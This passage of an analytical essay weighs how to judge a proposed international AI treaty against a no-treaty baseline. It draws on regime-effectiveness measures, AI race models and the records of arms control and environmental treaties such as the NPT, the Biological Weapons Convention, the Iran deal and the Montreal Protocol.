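Helm and Sprinz defined NR as a Nash equilibrium rather than as conditions before the treaty, because countries might have cut pollution anyway as technology improved or, in Eastern Europe, as the economy collapsed. In a Nash equilibrium, each country does the best it can for itself given what the others are doing, so it cuts emissions until a further cut would cost more than the damage it prevents at home. At the collective optimum, each country also counts the damage it does to its neighbors. A government regulating AI alone would similarly weigh the accidents its own citizens might suffer, while the optimum would count accidents everywhere.

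Nobody can observe NR, so they estimated it from interviews. For sulfur dioxide, they interviewed officials, environmental campaigners and academics in ten European countries, along with a veteran expert on the treaty system, and asked how far emissions would have fallen without that system. They used the answers to infer how much each government cared about pollution damage, and calculated CO from that, so an error in NR carries over into CO.

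CO also depends on assumptions about damage. Emissions fell by 49 percent, compared with an estimated 41 percent without the regime, so the regime contributed eight percentage points. If damage rises with the square of the excess pollution, the optimal cut was 62 percent and the regime scores 0.39. The same contribution scores only 0.24 if damage rises in proportion to the excess, because the optimal cut was then 76 percent.

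### One treaty against three baselines

Suppose that analysts could rate the safety of AI development from 0 to 100, and that an AI treaty would achieve 45 and a perfect treaty 90.

| Assumed world without the treaty | NR | Gain from the treaty | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic baseline | 30 | +15 | 0.25 |
| Worst-case race | 0 | +45 | 0.50 |
| Idealized market | 60 | −15 | −0.50 |

The treaty is the same in every row, but its benefit triples when measured against the worst-case baseline and becomes a loss when measured against the idealized market. Helm and Sprinz intended scores to range from 0 to 1 because they expected actual performance to lie between NR and CO, so the negative score falls outside their range.

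Whether this treaty is better than nothing doesn't depend on how good a perfect treaty would be. If a perfect treaty could reach only 60, this treaty's score would rise from 0.25 to 0.50, but its gain over no treaty would still be 15 points. Rejecting this treaty for its low score would be the nirvana fallacy.

The example also treats the treaty's performance as certain. Suppose instead that the treaty scores 60 if it holds and 20 if it collapses, compared with 30 if governments never sign it. A collapse could leave the world worse off than before if members that complied had fallen behind those that cheated. If p is the probability that the treaty holds, its expected score is 60p + 20(1 − p), which exceeds 30 when p is above 0.25. The score of 45 in the table corresponds to a 62.5 percent chance of holding.

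The general break-even probability is (NR − F) / (H − F), where H is the score if the treaty holds and F the score if it fails. Against a worst-case baseline of 0, this treaty is worth signing even if it is sure to collapse, because a failed treaty still scores 20. It is never worth signing if the baseline is an idealized market at 60, because even certain success would only equal that score. Two people could therefore agree that the treaty has a 40 percent chance of holding and still disagree about whether to sign it if they use different baselines. If a collapse would return the world to 30, any chance of success would justify the attempt, at least on a scale that leaves out the resources spent on trying.

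### Whether anyone can know the baseline

Oran Young, a founder of the study of international regimes, criticized the formula in *Inferences and Indices* (2001). He pointed out that a game can have several Nash equilibria, so theory may not identify a single NR. He also thought that a Nash equilibrium leaves no room for coordination between countries, so using it as the baseline assumes the worst case and exaggerates what regimes contribute. Young added that economic growth, population and technology also affect the outcome, and that people disagree about what an optimum is. A regime might score high on a measure limited to one goal even if its side effects outweighed its benefits.

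Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003), conceded that a game may have several equilibria but denied that a Nash equilibrium has to be a worst case. Some equilibria involve cooperation, and players may care about more than their own material interests. In some experiments, participants can keep their money or invest it in a common fund that benefits everyone. Purely selfish players would in theory invest nothing, but participants invest on average 40 to 60 percent of their money in a single round, and still 15 to 20 percent after five rounds. Hovi and colleagues added that the experts in the sulfur study knew how much countries had already been cooperating, so their estimates did not assume a world without cooperation.

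Their main defense was that a model can get the level of an outcome wrong but still predict the direction of a change. If two estimates of effectiveness contain roughly the same error, a researcher can still tell which is higher. This is a good defense for comparing treaties with each other. If one AI treaty would score 45 and another 55, the second is better by 10 points whatever NR is. But governments choosing between the first treaty and no treaty need to know whether NR is above or below 45. Young's criticism is therefore strongest on whether to have a treaty at all, the question that divides advocates of an AI treaty from skeptics.

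Young was not persuaded, and argued in *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003) that a faulty measure is not necessarily better than none. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal responded in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003) that their measure was imperfect but not fundamentally flawed. They explained that a researcher who knows only NR can tell whether a regime helped, but needs some idea of the optimum to judge whether it solved the problem.

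Advocates and skeptics need an estimate of the baseline even if they abandon the formula. Hovi and colleagues listed several ways to estimate it, including expert panels, simulations, statistical analysis and comparison with conditions before the regime. The last two work only for a regime that already exists, so analysts of a comprehensive AI treaty must rely mostly on experts and simulations. They can at least report a range. If NR is probably between 20 and 50, the treaty that scores 45 could bring anything from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 5.

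Hovi and colleagues also recommended changing as little of history as possible when imagining a world without a regime. This is another reason to compare MIRI's treaty with a world where governments are equally alarmed but have not adopted it.

### Why part of a good treaty can be worse than none

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if an economy cannot satisfy one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, satisfying the other conditions is in general no longer the best policy. The usual example is a polluting monopoly. Monopolists restrict output to keep prices high, so competition would normally make consumers better off. But if nobody taxes the pollution, competition raises output and may do more harm through dirty air than good through lower prices.

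An AI treaty could work the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world without a treaty scores 30 and a treaty that combines a ceiling on training with inspections scores 80. Inspections alone might score 40, because governments would at least learn what their rivals were building. A ceiling alone might score 20, because only honest developers would obey it.

The theorem shows that nobody can rank partial treaties by counting how many features of the ideal treaty they include, but it does not show that partial treaties usually fail. It qualifies Demsetz's view that an ideal can serve as a measuring standard, because the analyst has to measure results rather than resemblance to the ideal. The theorem also applies to deregulation, since removing one restriction brings a market closer to the textbook ideal but may leave people worse off if the restriction was offsetting other defects.

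Leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places outside the restriction, is a common reason why partial agreements achieve less than hoped. If some states limit AI training, developers, researchers and investors can move abroad, and customers can buy from foreign suppliers. If members buy fewer chips, chips may also become cheaper for everyone else. The leakage rate is the increase outside the agreement divided by the reduction inside it. If members cut risky training by 40 units and outsiders add 10, the rate is 25 percent and the total still falls by 30 units.

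If training is equally dangerous everywhere, an agreement backfires only when leakage exceeds 100 percent, but it can backfire at much lower rates if outsiders are more reckless. Suppose a unit of training abroad is five times as dangerous as a unit at home. The 10 additional units abroad then do as much harm as 50 at home, more than the 40 that members gave up. In general, danger rises if the leakage rate multiplied by the relative danger of outside training exceeds one. Members can try to reduce leakage by penalizing outsiders, as proposed climate clubs would do with tariffs.

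Outsiders may also slow down when members do. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's. Absorption contributes less as the gap closes, so the follower slows down when the leader pauses, and the leader stays ahead longer than one would expect from the size of its lead. If Gan is right about how knowledge spreads, a skeptic who assumes that rivals will keep their present speed during a pause overestimates how much the leader would lose by pausing.

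### *Racing to the Precipice*

Several later models of AI competition build on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds transformative AI first. The probability of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 would have a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

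Teams differ in how much they mind losing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the follower, where e is the level of enmity. The follower prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose and still win. With a gap of 0.2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses safety of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. With enmity of 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 percent.

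Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that additional teams and greater enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, they found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) showed that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed.

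These conclusions describe a race baseline because only their own fear of disaster restrains the teams in the model. It has no national laws, liability or customers who avoid unsafe developers. An earlier alternative, *To regulate or not* (2019), includes a mild restraint. Developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback, which becomes more likely the more often they break the rules.

*Racing to the Precipice* leaves laws out of its model, and adding an invented legal minimum shows how much they could matter. In the table, there are still two teams, with maximum enmity and a gap of 0.2.

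| Legal minimum for safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3, binding only the leader | Follower | almost 0.1 | about 90% |
| 0.5, binding only the leader | Follower | almost 0.3 | about 70% |
| 0.3, binding both | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5, binding both | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |

A weak rule that binds only the leader is worse than no rule. The leader can no longer cut its safety to 0.2, so the follower wins by cutting its own almost to 0.1. This supports critics who fear a treaty that only careful developers obey, but only when the rule is weak. A stricter rule on the leader alone is slightly better than none, because the follower can then win without cutting its safety so far.

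The table also shows how national law changes the value of a treaty. A perfectly enforced treaty that required full safety would reduce the risk by 80 percentage points if the alternative were a lawless race. If both teams already had to meet a minimum of 0.5 under national law, the same treaty would reduce the risk by 30 percentage points.

### Weak rules on one company

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) that a weak rule can also backfire among companies that work together. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist then adapts the system to a particular use and can make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which increases with the safety of the final product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

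In a simple case with equal revenue shares, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, the developer stops spending on safety, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference, and safety falls to 0.49. A minimum of 0.38 would lower it to 0.38 in the same way. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version of their model there is always some weak minimum on the specialist that reduces safety, provided that both companies receive part of the revenue.

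Minimum safety standards for both companies can work better than no regulation. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both companies would gain if they both spent more on safety, but without a rule neither could trust the other to do so.

The warning about weak rules depends on the baseline. The unregulated product reaches 0.50 only because customers pay for safety. If customers could not tell safe products from unsafe ones, neither company would spend anything on safety. No minimum could then make matters worse, because Laufer and colleagues proved that a minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. The warning therefore applies more to visible defects than to hidden dangers such as help with biological weapons. Laufer and colleagues also assume that companies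 always obey the minimum, and they model a supply chain, not rival states.

### Races that companies might slow by themselves

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI, and other industry leaders voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. In the model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits.

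The outcome depends on the hazard rate, which measures how likely a disaster is per unit of time. In one example, safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, and a company's own progress affects its profits twice as much as its rival's does. The critical hazard rates are then 0.5 and 1. If the hazard rate is constant, these values correspond to 39 and 63 percent chances of disaster in the time a racing company needs to advance by one unit of capability.

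Below the lower rate, the companies race, and lasting joint restraint is not an equilibrium, at least when each company responds only to the current state of the race. Above the upper rate, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, and the companies can keep pace with safety research. Between the two rates, both outcomes are possible. At a rate of 0.9, joint restraint earns each company 0.40 for every unit of its initial profit rate, while racing earns about 0.34. Both companies would prefer joint restraint, but a company whose rival always races does better by racing too.

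The middle range illustrates Young's objection that theory may not identify a single NR. A treaty that secured restraint there would help only if the companies would otherwise race. It might need only light penalties, since each company wants to slow down if the other does. Below the lower rate it would need heavy penalties, because racing is more profitable for both. The public might still want the treaty, since Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Executives who also cared about the victims would be more willing to slow down, so the model may understate voluntary restraint.

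Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion about information differs from that of *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, companies can see each other's systems only after a delay. A longer delay lets a cheating company build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, so in the middle range restraint may last only if the delay is short. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot change it later, so information mainly helps them judge how much safety to give up. Whether inspections would help therefore depends on whether developers can still change course after seeing the results. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how uncertainty about rivals of unequal ability affects investment in safety.

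How companies respond to danger also depends on whether the model assumes that stopping development ends the risk. If stopping does end the risk, a higher hazard leads companies to stop sooner. But existing systems may remain dangerous after their developers stop improving them. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows that in this case a uniform increase in the hazard prolongs the race, because companies that may not survive anyway have less to protect. Neither advocates nor skeptics can therefore infer from the danger of AI alone whether companies will race or be careful.

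Experiments provide a modest check on these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing chose unsafe development more often, and participants reacted to their opponents' most recent moves. The experiment tested people in a simplified game, not companies or governments. If developers behave similarly, the no-treaty baseline will change with the distance between competitors, and an estimate made when one developer is far behind may not hold once the gap closes.

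### How long an agreement lasts

The formula for E gives a regime one score, although the regime's performance may change from year to year. Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, argued that the Oslo-Potsdam measure does not deal adequately with time. This is a serious gap for an AI treaty because the technology needed to violate the treaty keeps improving.

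In Gan's model, two countries can sustain a pause if the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As available compute grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the level at which the countries stopped, so the other side has less time to respond. In one example, the countries can sustain the pause until month 18.9, though the exact figure depends on the values Gan chose. The model gives a reason to expect the probability that a treaty holds to fall over time. A treaty that passes the 25 percent test in its first year might fail it in its third unless members improve their monitoring.

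Negotiators can also limit the damage from a collapse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much each would improve the first defector's chance of winning the race. It finds that an agreement based on verification is likely to be more stable, even though members could abandon it suddenly, because the other side could respond just as quickly, leaving the defector with only a small lead. Suppose such a design raised the score after a collapse in the invented example from 20 to 28, still below the 30 expected without a treaty. The treaty would then need only about a 6 percent chance of holding to be worth signing, instead of 25 percent.

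## What past treaties achieved compared with having no treaty

Any estimate of whether an AI treaty would hold and what it would achieve has to draw on the record of earlier treaties. Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, according to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, but researchers have measured the effects of only a small fraction.

### The largest review of the evidence

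Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified the effect of a treaty among more than two countries. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, and those covered 53 treaties. The team had already published a protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, that listed comparisons by policy field, strength of enforcement and number of member countries, so the team chose these comparisons before seeing the results.

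The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and health. To combine them, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result to a Z-statistic, normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. This conversion loses information about the size of the effect. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by 10 percent with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and another cuts it by 2 percent with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The second treaty has the higher Z-statistic, 4 compared with 2, although the first cut pollution by five times as much. The pooled results are therefore much better evidence of how consistently researchers detected an effect than of how large it was.

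Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman report that some may have done harm. Researchers found worse human rights practices and more child labor in countries after they joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. They associated a trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), with two of the largest social benefits, less child labor and easier migration to new member countries.

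Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies were the only design feature associated with better results. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures made no detectable difference. Smaller negotiating forums also seemed to do better, and Poirier mentioned groups of fewer than about five countries in an interview for Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Researchers found the largest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller effects from ratification, and none from entry into force, as Hoffman wrote in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman and Poirier infer that negotiation changes governments more than legal obligation does, but the data would look the same if governments signed treaties when they had already begun to change.

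Skeptics of an AI treaty can fairly cite this review against the assumption that a signed agreement will work, but it is weaker support for doing without one. "No measurable effect" can mean that a treaty did nothing or that the studies were too weak to detect its effect, and an average near zero can combine successes with failures. Poirier and Hoffman advise that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement, but judging that requires an estimate of the effort, and the review measured only effects. It also did not test whether national laws or voluntary promises by companies do any better.

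The finding on enforcement is also only a correlation. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey. If so, adding penalties to a treaty that governments dislike would not produce the same results, and might lead them not to sign.

### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

Researchers usually assess what a treaty achieved by comparing countries that joined with countries that did not. This comparison can mislead because countries choose whether to join. Imagine 100 countries, of which 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons and all sign a treaty against them. Of the other 20, 10 sign under pressure and 10 stay out, and half of each group build a bomb. The treaty has changed no country's behavior, yet under 6 percent of members (5 of 90) have built a bomb, compared with 50 percent of non-members (5 of 10).

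This problem, called selection, affects all research on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes countries that never wanted a bomb, countries that wanted one but joined under pressure, and countries whose new leaders regretted an earlier government's decision to join. Countries in the last two groups have a strong incentive to pose as ones that never wanted a bomb. Researchers also have few cases and must guess when secret programs began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of events can change a result. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

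In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the possibility that countries already unlikely to seek nuclear weapons are more likely to join the NPT. According to CSIS, they estimated each country's chance of ratifying the treaty in a given year from its observable characteristics, then paired members with non-members that had similar chances. In this matched sample, the estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

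Matching corrects only for differences that researchers can observe. The NPT would look more effective than it was if governments that secretly wanted a bomb tended to stay out of the treaty, and less effective if they tended to join as cover. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can identify the treaty's effect with certainty.

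A treaty can also look useless because of which governments join it. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child mortality and vaccination, notes that some governments ratify human rights treaties with no intention of keeping them, perhaps to deflect criticism or to gain admission to an international organization. If repressive governments join for those reasons, members will have worse records whatever the treaty does. The study used synthetic control, which typically combines several countries that haven't joined the treaty into an artificial one whose earlier trend matches that of the country under study. The artificial country's later path is then used to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. The method works poorly once nearly every country has joined, because few countries are left to build the comparison from.

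Comparing NPT members with non-members can at best show how joining the treaty affected a country, not what would have happened if the treaty had never existed. The treaty may also have restrained non-members, for instance by making suppliers more reluctant to sell them nuclear equipment. If so, the comparison would underestimate the treaty's effect.

### High compliance and shallow promises

Advocates of treaties sometimes point out that states obey most of their international commitments. In the 1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded from this that enforcement matters little. They attributed most violations to unclear wording, lack of administrative capacity, or economic and social upheaval, and thought governments could solve these problems through consultation, technical help and more openness.

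Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, answered with a story about school orchestras. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts and finds few in either, although one has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which promises to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect members to break, so high compliance may show only that the promises were easy to keep.

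Downs and colleagues therefore looked at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The Oslo-Potsdam formula uses a similar baseline but measures what states did rather than what the treaty required. To illustrate why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, Downs and colleagues described two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent. As the agreed cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of cooperation. A treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 percent survives if each country would punish cheating by restoring its tariffs for two periods. Even a threat to restore them forever can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent.

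The history of arms control partly fits this theory. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at existing levels. SALT II reduced launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both superpowers could comply with little change to their plans. The later START treaty looks like a counterexample, because it cut warheads by about 40 percent without providing for enforcement. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet trend was no longer a fair baseline once the Soviet system had collapsed. Their reply is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to refute, since almost any deep agreement without penalties could be attributed to some other change.

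The more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers, several of which broke it. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, although the limit for converted ships was 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about those it knew of or suspected.

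Trade rules became easier to enforce in the 1990s. Under GATT, a country accused of breaking the rules could veto a ruling against it, and members imposed authorized sanctions only once. When governments agreed on deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization and removed the veto. Downs and colleagues believe the deeper cuts would have been impossible without these changes. Poirier, however, told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they included enforcement. Both claims can be true, because a country whose exports face new barriers can raise its own without waiting for a court. Downs and colleagues count this retaliation as enforcement, but a researcher who classifies treaties by their clauses would miss it.

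Downs and colleagues allow that shallow treaties may still bring sizable benefits. But if an AI treaty only required members to publish safety policies they already have, every member could comply and nothing would change. MIRI's draft would be very deep, since it would stop companies from doing what they are now spending heavily to do. High compliance with easier treaties is poor evidence that states would comply with MIRI's draft.

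### The Baruch Plan and what followed

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining onward. No state would be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and insisted on keeping its veto. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

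The Baruch Plan was never adopted, so we know what happened without the treaty but can only estimate what would have happened with it. Britain, France and China had joined the nuclear powers by 1964, and the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. The arms race that Baruch feared took place, but nuclear war did not, so the actual outcome was better than the worst case he had compared with an idealized treaty. That doesn't show the danger was small, since the world could have faced a high risk of nuclear war and still escaped one. The plan might not have removed the risk either. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb program in 1945, and inspectors would have had to find any secret plants in a closed country.

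The NPT, which opened for signature 22 years later, required much less. It let five states keep their weapons in return for a promise to work toward disarmament, and offered the others help with peaceful nuclear technology. An Argentine critic, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". Even so, North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*.

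In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four when he spoke and there are nine now, a number that the Belfer Center's *Durable Institution Under Fire* calls remarkable. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and he had a reason to stress the danger because he was arguing for a test ban, so the difference between his twenty and today's nine is not a reliable measure of how many nuclear states the NPT prevented. If twelve countries would have had the bomb by now without the NPT, it prevented three. American security guarantees to allies such as West Germany and Japan also reduced the demand for nuclear weapons and might have done so without any treaty.

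Case histories can narrow the range of plausible estimates. South Korea, for example, gave up a weapons program in the 1970s and ratified the NPT under heavy American pressure. A historian would have to ask whether the United States would have pressed as hard, or had as clear a demand to make, without the treaty. Together with Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate, such cases make it more likely than not that the NPT prevented some proliferation, but they don't support a precise number.

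North Korea's bomb is the standard example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's failure. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that this verdict overlooks what the treaty and its inspectors did to detect the program. Their point is fair if other governments could use the warning. Those governments had years of warning and still did not stop the program, so the failure was not in detection.

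### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

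The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the best case for critics who say that authoritarian states will cheat while others obey. Even so, the convention looks less bad when compared with having no treaty. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the BWC existed, so the convention did not disarm it. The Soviet Union would probably have run a large program anyway, though perhaps less secretly. If so, the convention made little difference to its most important violator. Defectors' testimony and archives are evidence of what the Soviet Union did, but they can't show how many smaller states would have started programs if no ban had made such weapons disreputable.

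The Biological Weapons Convention may also have given false reassurance. A government that believes an unverified ban is working will spend less on vaccines, detectors and intelligence. To show that the convention was worse than no treaty, a critic would need evidence that this happened and that the harm outweighed any restraint the convention placed on other countries.

Strengthening the BWC has proved difficult. Some lawyers now want governments to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the BWC and a UN Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for this, so states would only need to clarify it. The paper still predicts that consensus will be hard to reach.

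### How long agreements last

The nuclear deal that Iran signed with six world powers in 2015 was detailed and well inspected. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. The limits took effect in January 2016. The United States withdrew in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019. The central restrictions held for about three and a half years.

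Iran's conduct before and after the nuclear deal suggests that the restrictions mattered while they lasted. Before the deal, Iran had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000 in under a decade. After the deal broke down, it enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Neither period is a fully reliable guide to what Iran would have done without a deal. New American sanctions gave Iran a reason to escalate that it would not have had if the deal had never existed, and without a deal the United States or Israel might have attacked sooner. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, issued a statement on another American attack on 28 February 2026.

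Whether the deal counts as a success depends on how much value one places on a delay of a few years, and on whether an alternative would have produced a longer one. The deal also shows that the state under inspection is not always the most likely to defect. A change of government in Washington ended American participation, whereas critics of an AI treaty usually worry that China or Russia would cheat.

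The United States and Russia signed New START on 8 April 2010, according to a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and was in force for 15 years, from February 2011 until its term ended in February 2026. On-site inspections took place for only the first nine years. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

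When Russia suspended its participation in New START, it said it would still keep to the numerical limits. If that promise was sincere, the limits were close to what Russia would have chosen without the treaty, and the treaty's main contribution was the information each side got from inspections and notifications. The years after the treaty's expiry in February 2026 will be a better test of whether the limits made a difference, although the war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal have changed Russian and American plans for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

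### The Montreal Protocol

Advocates of international agreements often cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Nearly every country eventually joined, production collapsed, and the ozone layer is recovering. But in the 1990s some economists doubted that the protocol had made much difference. Downs and colleagues quote Scott Barrett, who thought it might not have increased global benefits much compared with no cooperation. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that the protocol formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and most of the early cuts did come before ratification.

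Atmospheric scientists at NASA later used a race baseline instead, assuming that production of these chemicals would have grown by 3 percent a year without regulation. In their simulation, about two-thirds of the ozone layer was destroyed by 2065. But once an ozone hole had appeared and scientists had explained it, at least some rich countries would have cut production on their own, as the United States had done for most aerosol sprays in 1978.

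The economists' baseline is also open to question because companies may have cut production before ratification in anticipation of the treaty. If so, the treaty caused some of the cuts used to argue that it was unnecessary. The estimates also came too early to capture most of the later measures, in which members tightened the original limits into a complete phase-out, restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and paid developing countries to switch. Voluntary action would probably have achieved a good part of the early reductions in rich countries, but it seems much less likely that it would have produced a nearly worldwide phase-out.

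Conditions were unusually favorable for the Montreal Protocol, however. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. Rich countries also stood to prevent enough skin cancer at home to justify acting even if other countries did not.

### How far these records apply to AI

The main advantage of the Montreal Protocol was that safer substitutes could do the same work at a similar price. Frontier AI has no such substitute, so a treaty limiting it would require companies and armies to give up something they value. In that respect MIRI's proposal is closer to the Washington Naval Treaty, which restricted weapons that its members badly wanted.

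The good record of trade agreements would also be hard to repeat with an AI treaty. Members of a trade agreement can close their markets to a member that cheats, and outsiders miss some of the benefits of membership. But a treaty that lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe would also make countries that refused to join safer. Negotiators could make an AI agreement more like a trade agreement by reserving something valuable, such as access to advanced chips, for members that comply.

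Nuclear history is a better guide to some parts of AI than others. Large training runs need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could look for data centers much as they look for enrichment plants. Algorithms and trained models are easier to hide and copy, and rules on them would face some of the same difficulties as the Biological Weapons Convention. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from the American nuclear security nonprofit NTI, lists three factors that may keep an arms control agreement viable: whether members can detect a significant violation, whether they detect it in time, and how they respond. The Iran deal was meant to leave about a year for a response. Under an AI treaty with a fixed limit on training, better algorithms would keep shortening the time available to respond.

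The small number of leading developers is more encouraging, since negotiations seem to work better with fewer parties. The American and Chinese governments have authority over most of the companies at the frontier. The NPT needed far more participants because dozens of countries could eventually have built a bomb. The number of AI developers will stay small only as long as frontier AI remains too expensive for everyone else, so an agreement between the two countries might have to become global within a few years.

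The nuclear record is least useful for estimating what would happen without an AI treaty. When Kennedy warned about the spread of nuclear weapons, people had known for almost two decades what one bomb could do to a city, and governments could make at least a rough guess at who might build the next one. AI experts still disagree about whether the systems a treaty would prohibit would kill everyone or mostly do useful work.

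## How AI companies behave without binding international rules

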